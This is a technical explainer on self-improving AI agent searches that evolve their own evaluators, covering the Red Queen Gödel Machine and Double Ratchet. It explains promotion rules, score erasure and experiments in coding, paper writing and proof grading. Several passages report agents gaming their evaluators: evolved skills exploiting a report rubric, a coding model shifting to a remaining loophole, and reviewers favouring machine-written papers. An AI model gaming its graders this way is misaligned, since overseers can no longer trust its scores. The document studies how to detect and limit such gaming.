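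Such changes are common enough to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored hundreds of access points to hosted models and found dozens of unexplained changes. Its method repeatedly records the probabilities a model assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer, then tests whether they have changed by more than chance would explain. In trials on models with known modifications, the method could detect a single step of further training.

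A monitor like this could show when the evaluator had changed, though it would not prevent the change. The search could then start a new epoch and delete the affected scores. Running an open model on one's own machines protects better, at least against updates by a provider, but the model may be a weaker judge.

### Promoting a challenger

At each checkpoint, the search compares the incumbent with every challenger that has at least five results on the anchor. Simply choosing the highest percentage would favour lucky evaluators with short records. The rule instead uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy,

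$$BB_{0.05}(e) = \text{the 5\% quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F),$$

where $S$ is the number of anchor items that evaluator $e$ got right and $F$ the number it got wrong. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is in light of the record, starting from the view that all accuracies are equally plausible. Its 5% quantile is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, if that description is right. The evaluator with the highest value wins.

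| Record on the anchor | Share right | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.607 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.636 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.729 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.725 |

A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 items therefore loses to an incumbent that is right on 80 of 100, with a score of about 0.64 against 0.73. Ten items are too few to rule out that a mediocre evaluator got lucky. If the challenger reaches 18 of 20, it narrowly wins. A challenger that loses stays in the archive, where it can collect more results and compete again at a later checkpoint.

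If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays, because the search loses many of its scores when the evaluator is replaced. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the same cautious estimate to select its final agent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses it both to select the final agent and to decide whether to replace the evaluator.

The promoted evaluator always has a cautious estimate at least as high as the incumbent's. It can still be less accurate in truth, because both estimates come from samples. Let $U(e)$ be an evaluator's true accuracy on the kind of item in the anchor, and suppose that every candidate's estimate is within $\eta$ of it. If $e^*$ is the winner and $e$ is any other candidate, then

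$$U(e^*) \;\ge\; BB(e^*) - \eta \;\ge\; BB(e) - \eta \;\ge\; U(e) - 2\eta.$$

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is off by at most $\eta$, and the middle step holds because $e^*$ had the highest estimate. The winner is therefore at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the best candidate. In the worst case, the rule overrates the winner by $\eta$ and underrates the best candidate by $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.04, the winner is at most eight percentage points less accurate than the best candidate.

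The bound is useful only when every candidate has a long record, because the estimate is low by design and very low for short records. If an evaluator that got 9 out of 10 right really is 90% accurate, its estimate is off by 0.26 and the bound is 0.52, which is too loose to be of much use. If an evaluator that got 80 out of 100 right really is 80% accurate, the error is 0.075 and the bound is 0.15.

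Errors can also add up over a run. If each promotion has at most a 5% chance that the new evaluator's true accuracy is below its estimate, the chance that ten promotions are all sound is at least 50%. This worst-case figure assumes that the 5% limit still holds after the search has picked the winner from many candidates. The more candidates are scored on the same test, the more likely it is that the top score was due to luck.

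### Deleting scores and earning them back

When an evaluator is replaced, the search applies selective erasure, deleting only the scores that depended on that evaluator. Each score in the archive is labeled with the evaluators that affected it and the version of each. An evaluator can affect a score by grading the work, helping to produce it, or helping to choose the task. After deleting the scores, the search recalculates every total that contained them, including the clade totals.

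Suppose a workspace's writer got 12 of 20 papers past the frozen reviewer, and its own reviewer was right on 16 of 20 anchor items, for an overall record of 28 out of 40, or 70%. Replacing the frozen reviewer removes the writer's results from the record, leaving the 16 out of 20 on anchor items. If the new reviewer then passes only 6 of 20 papers, the overall record becomes 22 out of 40, or 55%.

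Right after a replacement, this workspace's rank therefore depends entirely on how well it reviews papers. Coding runs keep more evidence because test results do not depend on the code reviewer. Deleting everything would be simpler but would discard results that are still valid. If everything were kept, the ranking would still depend on a standard no longer in use. In a control run that kept the old scores, new evaluators barely changed the ranking.

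The search re-scores a workspace only when it next selects that workspace for testing, since it may never return to many of the old ones. The role that lost its scores now has the fewest results, so the search tests it first. If the old papers are still stored, the new reviewer can grade those, which avoids writing new ones.

Selective erasure deletes scores but keeps the agents, so a trick that fooled the old reviewer remains in the workspace's code, and in the descendants that inherited it, until a later edit removes it or low scores steer the search elsewhere. The tree also keeps its shape, which Iacob and colleagues note may reflect choices of which workspaces to develop that made sense only under an outdated evaluator.

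### Why the checkpoints grow further apart

Each replacement can invalidate nearly every score collected so far, so late replacements are the expensive ones. If every one of 12,288 evaluations could trigger a full re-scoring of everything before it, the total could reach

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 12{,}288 \approx 75.5 \text{ million}.$$

The system therefore allows replacements only at checkpoints, after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, with the number doubling each time. The last checkpoint within the budget comes at 8,192. Even if every checkpoint led to a replacement and every earlier score needed replacing, the total would be

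$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 8{,}192 = 16{,}383.$$

In general, doubling keeps the total below twice the budget, which is 24,576 here. Each checkpoint exposes one more score than all the earlier checkpoints combined, so the sum is always just under twice its last term. If each checkpoint comes at $\rho$ times the previous one, the limit for a budget of $B$ evaluations is $\rho B/(\rho - 1)$.

Evenly spaced checkpoints would require more re-scoring. Placing one every 1,000 evaluations would give 12 checkpoints, two fewer than the doubling schedule, but could require 78,000 re-scorings. The difference comes from the second half of the run, where an even schedule has six checkpoints and the doubling schedule has one. Re-scoring happens only on demand, so the actual number should be lower under either schedule.

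Doubling also means that the last evaluator guides at least the final third of the run, which helps if later evaluators are better. But late checkpoints are far apart. If agents learn to game the evaluator shortly after evaluation 4,096, the search cannot replace it until evaluation 8,192 and uses another third of the budget pursuing a misleading score. The schedule limits the work of replacing evaluators but does not respond to signs that one has stopped working.

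### An adversarial pool for the evaluator's blind spots

An anchor of human-written papers can't measure how a reviewer judges AI-written ones. Two reviewers may agree with the human decisions equally often even though one is far too generous to AI-written papers. A writer agent would easily get good reviews from the generous one.

The system can add an adversarial pool of agent-written papers to expose this kind of weakness. The pool is empty until the first reviewer is replaced. At each replacement, the search rebuilds the pool from papers the outgoing reviewer had accepted, and it rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A successor with the same blind spot as its predecessor will do badly on these papers.

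With the pool in place, a reviewer's score has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{good anchor papers accepted}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{bad anchor papers rejected}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{pool papers rejected}).$$

Half of the score is the rate at which the reviewer accepts good papers, and the other half is the rate at which it rejects bad ones, so a reviewer that rejects everything would get 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything. The actual rule replaces each raw percentage with the same cautious estimate as before.

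The pool can change a decision. Suppose the incumbent accepts 90% of the good anchor papers and rejects 70% of the bad ones, while a challenger accepts 80% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones. On an anchor with equal numbers of good and bad papers, both are right 80% of the time, so the incumbent stays. But if the incumbent rejects 20% of the pool papers and the challenger rejects 60%, the incumbent scores 0.675 and the challenger 0.75, so the challenger replaces it.

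In an earlier version of the method, the pool affected reviewers' scores during the search, but promotion depended only on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues have since added the pool to the promotion rule, so promotion now depends partly on examples whose labels nobody has checked.

Every paper in the pool counts as one that a reviewer should reject, though some may be good. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 30 AI-written papers and five deserved it. A reviewer that judges all 30 correctly scores about four points lower than one that rejects them all, if their anchor results are equal. As the writers improve, the share of good papers in the pool should grow, and so will the penalty for recognising them. The anchor limits the penalty because it supplies three-quarters of the score, but its papers are human-written, so it does little to protect good AI-written papers from rejection.

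### The limit of the anchor

The anchor protects against the risk that the evaluator could drift towards whatever standard the agents find easiest to meet. It requires a new evaluator to agree with trusted labels at least as convincingly as the old one did. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the evaluator to improving in ways the labels already measure. If the labels record whether a conference accepted a paper, the search can find reviewers that predict those decisions better, but it can't reward a reviewer for recognising an important paper that the conference turned down.

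The labels may also be wrong, which "The Red Queen Gödel Machine" acknowledges about its own anchors for reviewing papers and grading proofs. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong. A reviewer that judges every paper correctly would match only 90 labels, while one that reproduces the conference's ten mistakes along with its correct decisions would match all 100. The promotion rule would choose the second reviewer, and its bias would then shape every writer in the next epoch.

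The anchor is a frozen evaluator that scores other evaluators, so it can saturate like any other. On an anchor of 100 items, each used once, an incumbent that gets all of them right has a cautious estimate of 0.97. No challenger can score higher, so the incumbent stays for the rest of the run, however much the agents improve. People can add harder examples to the anchor, but then they are again improving an evaluation by hand, this time the one that scores the evaluators.

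Iacob and colleagues want to move past this limit by using the anchor as a constraint instead of the target. Evaluators would have to stay accurate on the trusted labels while competing on other qualities. The adversarial pool is an early attempt, since it rewards evaluators for distinguishing human from machine work, which the conference decisions never recorded. But someone still has to decide that rejecting the machine-written papers is an improvement.

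## What the Red Queen Gödel Machine experiments show

Iacob and colleagues tested the method on two coding benchmarks, scientific paper writing, olympiad proof writing and reward design for a simulated robot. Their main baseline combines the self-editing agents of HyperAgents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps the same evaluator for the whole run. Except on the robot task, the main comparisons use one search per method on each benchmark. The error margins therefore account for variation in which tasks were in the final test but not for variation between searches, and a second search with the same settings could produce a noticeably better or worse agent.

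### Coding, where tests already exist

On Polyglot, executable tests score the coder, and a co-evolving code reviewer gives a second verdict on each patch (a proposed change to the code). The reviewer's anchor is CRAVE, a dataset of code changes that real projects accepted or rejected. The best coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%), against 116 (69.9%) for the baseline. The standard error of such a difference is about five percentage points, so the two pass rates are practically equal.

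The saving in tokens is larger. The search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the baseline to reach its best coders, counting each output token as five input tokens. A coder works through a task in many steps, while the reviewer answers in a single call, so a fixed number of evaluations uses fewer tokens when some of them are reviews.

A newer experiment uses a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from 91 software repositories. The researchers split the tasks into 28 for training, 57 for validation and 28 for the final test, and kept all tasks from the same repository together. The reviewer's anchor consists of one working and one failing patch per task, both written by AI models. The failing patches are hard to spot because they pass 91% of the tests on average.

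| Coder | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% (23 tasks) | 85.7% (24) | 85.7% (24) |
| Baseline | 75.0% (21 tasks) | 78.6% (22) | 82.1% (23) |
| Standard coder, four attempts per task | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

"Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Both searches ran their coders at low effort, where the new method leads by two tasks. At high effort it leads by one, and the baseline's evolved coder does no better than the standard one. Switching the standard coder from low to high effort raises its score by 14 points, about as much as the search did. The same switch adds only six points on the full benchmark, so these 28 tasks are not very representative.

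The token savings did not carry over to DeepSWE, where the Red Queen Gödel Machine used 587 million tokens before it produced its best coder and the baseline used 429 million. Validation uses about two-thirds of the tokens in a full run, so running validation on a cheaper model is the obvious way to save money. Iacob and colleagues did this for paper reviewing and cut the estimated cost about 13-fold with almost the same accuracy. According to their blog post, they have not yet tried it on coding or proofs.

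### Did the code reviewer cause the gain?

The DeepSWE search replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but it had made only three of those replacements when it produced the winning coder. By then, the reviewer's score on the anchor had risen from 0.03 to 0.22, and it later reached 0.48. (The cautious estimate used for promotion is low for evaluators with short records, which is probably why these scores are below the 0.5 that guessing would earn.)

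Iacob and colleagues also compared the verdicts that each reviewer gave during the search with the test results for the same patches. These are the figures for the later reviewers:

| Score on the anchor | Patches judged | Working patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 150 | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.22 | 262 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| 0.22 | 232 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 0.36 | 201 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
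| 0.48 (final reviewer) | 1,181 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

Every reviewer before the final one accepted nearly everything. Suppose coder A solves 80% of its tasks and coder B solves 60%, and the chance of acceptance depends only on whether a patch works. The reviewer in the top row would accept 93.9% of A's patches and 93.6% of B's. It would add almost the same amount to both coders' scores, so it would barely help the search distinguish them.

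The final reviewer does better, but mainly because it rejects far more patches. It rejected 810, of which 574 worked. The labels in its anchor come from tests, so those 574 rejections are mistakes by its own standard, whatever the code looked like. Of the patches it accepted, 83% worked, compared with 75% of all the patches it saw. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, while its predecessors accepted 85%. The 95% interval for that drop is 12 to 80 percentage points.

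The reviewers' verdicts on the coder's patches can therefore hardly explain the two extra tasks. Iacob and colleagues' explanation is that most edits improve code that both roles use. On Polyglot, 90% of the accepted edits changed shared code or infrastructure, and on DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code changes touched shared code or both roles. Such edits could help the coder even if the reviewer judging its patches were useless, because the search also rewards each workspace for how well its own reviewer does on the anchor. The history of the winning DeepSWE coder fits this explanation. One early edit made the reviewer read the repository before judging a patch and also gave the coder a checklist of the task's requirements.

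But an edit to shared code doesn't necessarily help the coder, because it can improve reviewing while leaving coding unchanged or making it worse. The winner's last change let the coder add new regression tests, which check that working features stay working, and the baseline's search found the same change independently. The experiments don't include a run that keeps both roles and both anchors but leaves the reviewer's verdicts out of the coder's score. If that run matched the full method, the shared code would be the likely cause of the lead. The lead is two tasks in 28, so it could also be luck.

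### Paper writing

Papers have no equivalent of a test suite, so the evaluator matters much more here. The anchor is APReS, a dataset of papers with accept and reject decisions. The writer gets the title and abstract of one of these papers and writes a paper to match. For the final test, each writer produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers judged them. One reviewer was a prompt from Sakana AI, a company that builds automated research systems, and another came from the published HyperAgents work. The other two came from the baseline and the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The reviewers also judged 100 human-written papers, half of which had been accepted.

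| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Co-evolved writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| HyperAgents | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Baseline | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 28.8% | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The average acceptance rate nearly doubles, from 21.8% to 40.5%. One of the four reviewers evolved alongside the winning writer, but leaving it out changes the averages only a little, to 25.7% and 43.7%. With only the two reviewers from outside the study, the averages are 6.5% and 22.5%. The difference is well beyond the sampling error for three of the four reviewers, and this is statistically the strongest result of the study.

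The result is harder to interpret. All four reviewers are the same language model, GPT-5.5, with different instructions, so the panel is less diverse than it looks. GPT-5.5 also wrote the papers. The panel accepts the co-evolved writer's papers more often than those written by humans, yet the writer started as a single call to a language model, and none of the edits that led to its best version let it run experiments. If papers with no experiments behind them do better than real submissions, the panel is probably rewarding how a paper reads. No human expert scored the papers, which Iacob and colleagues list as a limitation.

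Some of the edits that led to the best writer were repairs that let it continue a paper from where the output had stopped, set a longer target length and recovered papers returned in the wrong format. Almost any reviewer, fixed or changing, will prefer a complete paper to a truncated one. Other edits added instructions to keep claims within the evidence and avoid pleading for acceptance.

The baseline's search also relied on a poor evaluator, the Sakana AI reviewer, which rejects nearly everything and accepted only one of the baseline writer's 100 final papers. With so few acceptances, the search had little information to guide it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of changing the evaluator during the run with the effect of the initial choice of evaluator.

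Most of the improvement came early. The search's workspace with the highest average over writing and reviewing had used 44.6 million tokens, about as many as the baseline's best writer, and its papers already had an acceptance rate of 38.8%. The best specialist writer took 221.8 million tokens to reach 40.5%, a difference within the margin of error. In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues expect longer runs to compound the effect, with each generation facing a more discerning evaluator, but the paper results show little sign of that yet.

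### Self-preference and its correction

The baseline's reviewer was the most accurate of the four on human papers, agreeing with the real decision on 88 of 100, but it was also the most lenient toward machine-written ones. It accepted 45% of the human papers, 64% of the baseline writer's and 86% of the co-evolved writer's.

Iacob and colleagues used the adversarial pool of papers that the previous reviewer had accepted to correct this generosity. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 31% of the co-evolved writer's papers. Its evolved instructions require a paper to meet several conditions at once, including a clear contribution and sound methods, whereas the original prompt only instructed the reviewer to read carefully and make a decision.

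The correction lowered the reviewer's accuracy to 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer, mostly because it rejected more good human papers. Its figures imply that it accepted 31 of the 50 successful submissions and one of the 50 unsuccessful ones. The baseline reviewer accepted about ten more of the good papers and two or three more of the bad ones. Co-evolution did not beat the baseline without the pool's influence either, since the best specialist reviewer from the same search scored 84%.

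Equal acceptance rates are also a rough test of fairness, because a fair reviewer would produce them only if the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones, and nobody has checked that. The corrected reviewer accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, a third of its rate for human papers, which might be accurate or too harsh. The Sakana AI reviewer accepted papers from both machine writers less often than human papers. To separate bias from a real difference in quality, the researchers would need expert verdicts on both kinds of paper.

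Other evidence does point to a bias. Iacob and colleagues cite research in which self-preference was correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own text. The preference persisted even when the model's own output was worse, so a difference in quality can't explain it in those cases.

### Proof writing

Graders of mathematical proofs are less prone to this bias because they see a reference solution. The anchor is IMO-GradingBench, a set of proofs that human graders marked. During the search, a proof passes only if the frozen grader gives it 7 out of 7. In the final test, each prover attempted 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three automated graders marked the results. The comparison includes a hand-built prover by Huang and Yang, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.

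The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, the hand-built prover 4.07 and the baseline's prover 3.73. The standard errors are about 0.4, but they are calculated as if the 60 marks were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because three graders marked the same 20 sets of answers.

The co-evolved prover had the highest average across the three graders, but one of them had evolved with it. Without that grader's marks, the co-evolved prover averages 4.03 and loses its lead over the hand-built prover, which averages 4.08. It still beats the baseline's prover, which averages 3.60. The averages imply that the grader that evolved with it gave it about 4.9, nearly a full mark above the average from the other two.

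The three graders' full-credit rates differed only for the specialist prover. Its own grader gave full credit to 60% of its proofs, while the other two gave full credit to 40% and 45%. Each grader gave full credit to 55% of the hand-built prover's proofs and to 45% of the proofs from both the baseline and the search's best all-rounder.

This could mean that the prover learned what its grader rewards. But the co-evolved grader also agrees with human marks better than the baseline's grader does, and its biggest improvement came from an edit that stopped it marking down terse proofs that humans accept. If the prover writes terse but correct proofs, its own grader may be the one marking them correctly. Mathematicians could settle the question by marking the proofs by hand, since there are only twenty.

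The gain in proof writing came late, unlike the gain in paper writing. At 37.9 million tokens, the all-rounder only matched the baseline's prover, and the specialist took 88.0 million tokens. One of the last edits in the specialist's history turned off a self-revision step that an earlier version had added. The agent that made the edit recorded that revision could turn a correct, detailed proof into a weaker one that relied on citing theorems.

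### Robot rewards

The robot experiment, which has no learned evaluator, tests the more general idea that a search can change its standard at set points. The agent writes a reward function, a formula that determines which movements a learning algorithm reinforces. A fixed program uses the formula to train a simulated four-legged robot from scratch, then measures how well the robot walks, using a score that the agent cannot change.

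In one arm, the validation tasks were plain walking throughout. In the other, the researchers added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50, on a schedule set in advance. The final task was jumping, which had not been practised in either arm. Each arm had five searches, and the best agent from each search wrote six new reward functions for jumping.

The robot's torso reached an average height of 0.365 metres with the changing tasks and 0.306 metres with the fixed ones. A trial counts as a jump if the torso rises above 0.349 metres. But a reward function that fails to load scores zero, and one failure in six would lower an average of 0.365 to 0.304. More reliable code could therefore explain the whole difference, even if no robot jumped higher. The result is still useful because this is the only one of the study's main comparisons in which the searches were repeated. It supports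 changing the tasks on a hand-written schedule, which is simpler than letting the evaluator evolve.

### Removing one part at a time

Iacob and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method switched off, using cheaper models. The clearest result in the paper domain came from the run with a fixed reviewer. By the end, that reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish good papers from better ones. In the three runs that replaced the reviewer, acceptance was about 90%. Each run used its own reviewer, so these rates don't show which writer was best.

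The fixed-reviewer run scored 78.2% on the anchor for reviewing, with a margin of 4.4 points. The run with replacements but no adversarial pool scored 91.2%, with a margin of 7.4 points, so the two intervals don't quite overlap. The full method scored 95.0%, but its margin is more than ten points, so this result can't be distinguished from the 91.2%. These high figures also overstate how good the winners are, because the search picked them from many candidates for their scores on that same anchor.

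The proof experiments gave these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Version | Prover's score out of 7 | Grader's exact agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.60 (2.55–4.67) | 67.3% (57.6–76.9) |
| No adversarial pool | 3.14 (2.13–4.20) | 58.8% (47.6–69.8) |
| No evaluator replacements | 2.64 (1.74–3.55) | 56.0% (44.7–67.2) |
| Coupled control | 3.05 (2.11–4.04) | 65.7% (55.9–75.1) |

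The full method scores highest in both columns, but all the intervals in each column overlap. The coupled control comes closest to the experiment missing from the coding runs. Its prover and grader could both evolve in a shared workspace, while the evaluator that guided the search stayed fixed. Its grader came within two points of the full method's, which suggests that most of the benefit for grading may come from working on both roles together. Its prover was about half a mark behind, so the changing evaluator may have helped more with proving.

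The data support even that reading only weakly. The coupled control and the version without replacements both kept one evaluator throughout, yet their graders differ by almost ten points. Unless some other difference between the two set-ups matters a great deal, this gap roughly indicates how much two searches can differ by chance.

The control run without selective erasure tested whether old scores need to be erased. Iacob and colleagues compared the ranking of agents before and after each evaluator replacement using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is unchanged and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Without erasure, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above. With erasure, it settled well below 1 and did not recover as new scores came in, although the best line of agents survived. Erasure therefore lets a new evaluator change which agents the search favours. This does not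 show that the new ranking is better, since an inaccurate evaluator would also change it. The run without erasure ended with a reviewer accuracy of 92.9%, close to the full method's 95.0%.

Iacob and colleagues interpret the reshuffling as a curriculum in which each evaluator sets a stricter standard than the last. This description fits the paper reviewer but is less true of the other evaluators. The three code reviewers promoted on Polyglot successively narrowed the grounds for failing a patch, and the proof grader improved by becoming more lenient towards terse proofs. The anchor rewards agreement with its labels, so an evaluator that starts out too strict can improve by becoming less strict.

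## Double Ratchet: building a metric from ten trusted examples

The Red Queen Gödel Machine starts with an existing evaluator and chooses new ones by their record on an anchor. Many organisations have neither an evaluator nor an anchor. A bank that wants an agent to write internal reports, for example, may have thousands of old reports but no agreed way to score them. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation with a system called Double Ratchet. The system uses only ten trusted examples to evolve a metric, which is a procedure for scoring a piece of work, and uses that metric to improve an agent. (A different Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

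### The metric loop

The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. A search creates detectors, revises them, retires the weak ones and tries different combinations, favouring those that agree with the ten examples in the anchor. Ten labels leave many combinations tied, so the search also rewards consensus on unlabelled outputs, which are easy to collect. A second labelled set, which the search never uses, is used to audit the result.

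Here is an invented metric for business reports. Every report starts with a score of 1 and loses points for each defect found:

| Detector | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A figure in the text contradicts a table | 0.5 |
| A claim has no source | 0.3 |
| The report has no summary | 0.2 |

Suppose the anchor contains report A, labelled "good", and report B, labelled "poor". The metric scores A at 0.3, with penalties for a contradictory figure and a missing summary, and B at 0.7, with a penalty only for an unsourced claim. This ranks B above A, contrary to the labels, and the error can be found by checking the penalties. A's text gives sales of 12 million and its table gives 11.96 million, so the detector wrongly flagged rounding as a contradiction. Once the detector allows for rounding, A scores 0.8 and the order matches the labels. If the summary detector flagged good reports as often as poor ones,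 that would be a reason to retire it during the search.

A language model acting as judge could make the same mistake about rounding, but the mistake would be harder to find and harder to fix without changing other verdicts. This is the main reason to build a metric from parts that people can inspect.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds something similar in a single pass. The system writes 17 new model-based metrics for a task, adds candidates from a library of 48 existing ones, and uses regression to weight the most useful of them so that the total predicts human ratings. The paper also includes two tests that need no further labels. A metric's score should drop when a model deliberately makes an output worse, and it should hold steady when the output is only reworded. The faulty detector above would fail the second test, since rounding a figure does not make a report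 worse.

### The skill loop

Double Ratchet uses the evolved metric to drive a second loop, which improves the agent's skills. A skill here is a short piece of written guidance that the agent can consult before a task. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, an earlier paper by the same seven people, describe a loop of this kind in detail:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, using at most one skill on each, and a grader passes or fails the results.
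2. The language model labels each failure with the kind of mistake behind it.
3. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model writes a skill to prevent it. The skill covers when it applies, what to avoid and what to check before answering.
4. The loop retires skills with poor records and keeps no more than 50 active.

The experiment used 100 hard problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python exercises, with 60 for training and 40 held out. Over 100 rounds, the held-out pass rate rose from about 26% to 58%, although the language model never changed. Without skills, the pass rate stayed flat. In a typical run, the loop wrote about 152 skills and retired 89 of them.

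That experiment used real software tests for grading. Replacing them with a poor metric would make every step worse. If the metric passed faulty work, it would hide the failures that new skills are supposed to come from and keep bad skills in use. It could also fail good work, which would lead the model to write guidance against mistakes that hadn't happened.

The retirement rule is especially sensitive to how strict the metric is. *Ratchet* retires a skill after at least 100 uses if its failures outnumber its successes by at least 10% of the uses. A skill with 45 passes and 55 failures is therefore retired, even if the agent would have passed only 26 of those tasks without it. Under such a rule, a metric that ranks every output correctly but is too strict overall could cause every skill in the library to be retired. *SkillLift* (2026), which also evolves skills with a learned rubric (a list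 of grading criteria), has a looser requirement, since its rubric only has to put the skills in the right order.

In Double Ratchet, the two loops affect each other. The skills change what the agent produces, and the metric then has to work on the new outputs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a whole reviewer when a better one is available, whereas a metric made of detectors can change one detector at a time.

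### Recovering 88 to 110% of the gain

There was no existing metric to beat, so Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of a good metric their evolved one could deliver. They ran the same skill loop with a reference evaluator and compared the gains on held-out tasks:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{evolved}} - S_0}{S_{\text{reference}} - S_0},$$

where $S_0$ is the score before the skills evolve, and the other two are the scores after evolving skills with each evaluator. If the reference takes an agent from 30% to 60%, a share of 88% means the evolved metric takes it to about 56%, and a share of 110% means 63%.

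The result was between 88% and 110% across three domains: MBPP+, Spider 2.0-Snow and report writing. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the agent turns questions about large company databases into SQL queries. Report writing has no ground truth, so the best available rubric served as the reference.

A share above 100% could mean that the evolved metric guided the search better than the tests did. A failed test may show only that the code is wrong, while a detector identifies a specific defect, which is more useful to a model writing guidance. Skills evolved with the real tests might also fit the training tasks too closely. The share does not mean that the evolved metric judges code better than the tests do, because the tests define the held-out score.

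A share above 100% could also be luck. The three main runs in *Ratchet* gained 32.8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If two equally good methods varied that much, the ratio of their gains would typically differ from 100% by about eight points with one run each, and by four or five with three runs each. Those gains were calculated from averages over ten rounds at the start and end of each run. A single test on 40 problems is much noisier, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The share is also sensitive to small changes when the reference gain is small. If ground truth helps an agent solve ten more problems, one extra problem moves the share from 100% to 110%.

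So the figures above 100% deserve little weight, but the lower end is impressive. A metric that began with ten labels recovered most of the benefit of real tests in two domains that have such tests. Ryan and colleagues also found that their learned metrics could work as well as a verifiable reward for improving a system, even though the metrics were far from matching human judgment. On product descriptions, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary model judge. Apparently an evaluator can misjudge many individual outputs and still guide a search usefully.

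The report-writing result is weaker evidence. Its yardstick is the gain achieved with a rubric, and a rubric can reward the wrong things.

### The collapse without anchor guards

Zhang and colleagues also tested the metric loop with parts removed. Without the guards that tie the metric to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a vacuous detector, whose verdicts carry no information about quality. The metric did not collapse when they removed the lifecycle, which creates, revises and retires detectors.

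Consensus alone isn't enough to judge a detector. Copies of a detector that never flags anything would agree on every output, so it would get a perfect consensus score. On an anchor of five good reports and five poor ones, that detector would be right about only the five good reports, while a detector that caught three of the poor ones and raised no false alarms would be right about eight.

Detectors can also fail by flagging too much. A detector that flags everything is useless, even though it catches every flaw. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI agent writes detectors for flaws in code without any correct labels, and a critic picks out likely false alarms. When the researchers removed the critic's output, the share of alarms that were real fell from 78% to 64%, while the share of real flaws that the detectors caught rose from 73% to 83%. Neither change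 was statistically significant, but the direction makes sense, because without the critic nothing pushed the agent to remove detectors that were too loose.

The lifecycle may still be useful despite the ablation, since a metric can get worse without collapsing. But the ablation suggests that safety comes from an external check that can show when the search over detectors is wrong, and that even an elaborate search needs one.

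### How the skills gamed the report rubric

In report writing, the anchor was not enough to stop the evolved skills from gaming the rubric. An independent judge outside the loop caught the problem, and adding one detector repaired the rubric. A task-aware judge, which considered what each report was meant to do, then preferred the evolved skills' outputs to those from before the skills evolved in 77% of decided pairs.

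The repair was small, which counts in favour of detectors. A new detector adds a penalty for one trick, whereas fixing a learned reward model might have required new labels and another round of training, which could have changed its other scores. But when Beigi and colleagues closed all but one of the loopholes their coding model was using, it moved to the remaining one, and skills could also shift to loopholes that no detector covers. The 77% is some evidence that this didn't happen here, or at least that it didn't cancel out the real improvements.

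The meaning of the 77% figure depends on what counts as a decided pair. In *SiriusDeliver* (2026), which describes a system for building data warehouses at Tencent, each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. Under a rule like that, 77% of decided pairs can be much less than 77% of all pairs. If the judge were undecided on 40% of them, it would have preferred the new report in 46% of all pairs and the old one in 14%, which is still a clear win but a less dramatic one.

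The comparison is also with the agent's own starting point. It shows that the skills helped overall after the repair, but not how much harm the gaming had done or whether a better rubric from the start would have produced better reports.

### How much ten examples can pin down

Ten labels are very few for a search that tries many candidates. A metric that labels work good or poor at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. Among 1,000 such metrics, the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Real detectors should do better than chance because they check for things that plausibly make work worse, such as a missing source. The search then needs the ten examples only to choose between sensible criteria, which is probably why so few can be enough.

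The second labelled set helps to expose metrics that matched the first ten labels by luck. A metric that did so by guessing would again have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching another ten. This protection weakens if developers keep revising the metric until it passes the audit.

If a metric judges all ten examples correctly, the cautious estimate that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses for its evaluators would put its accuracy at only about 76%. Rare defects are a bigger worry. If a defect occurs in 5% of reports, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen reports contain no example of it. A defect that appears only after the skills have started to exploit the metric can't be in an anchor collected beforehand, which may be why the gaming of the report rubric went undetected.

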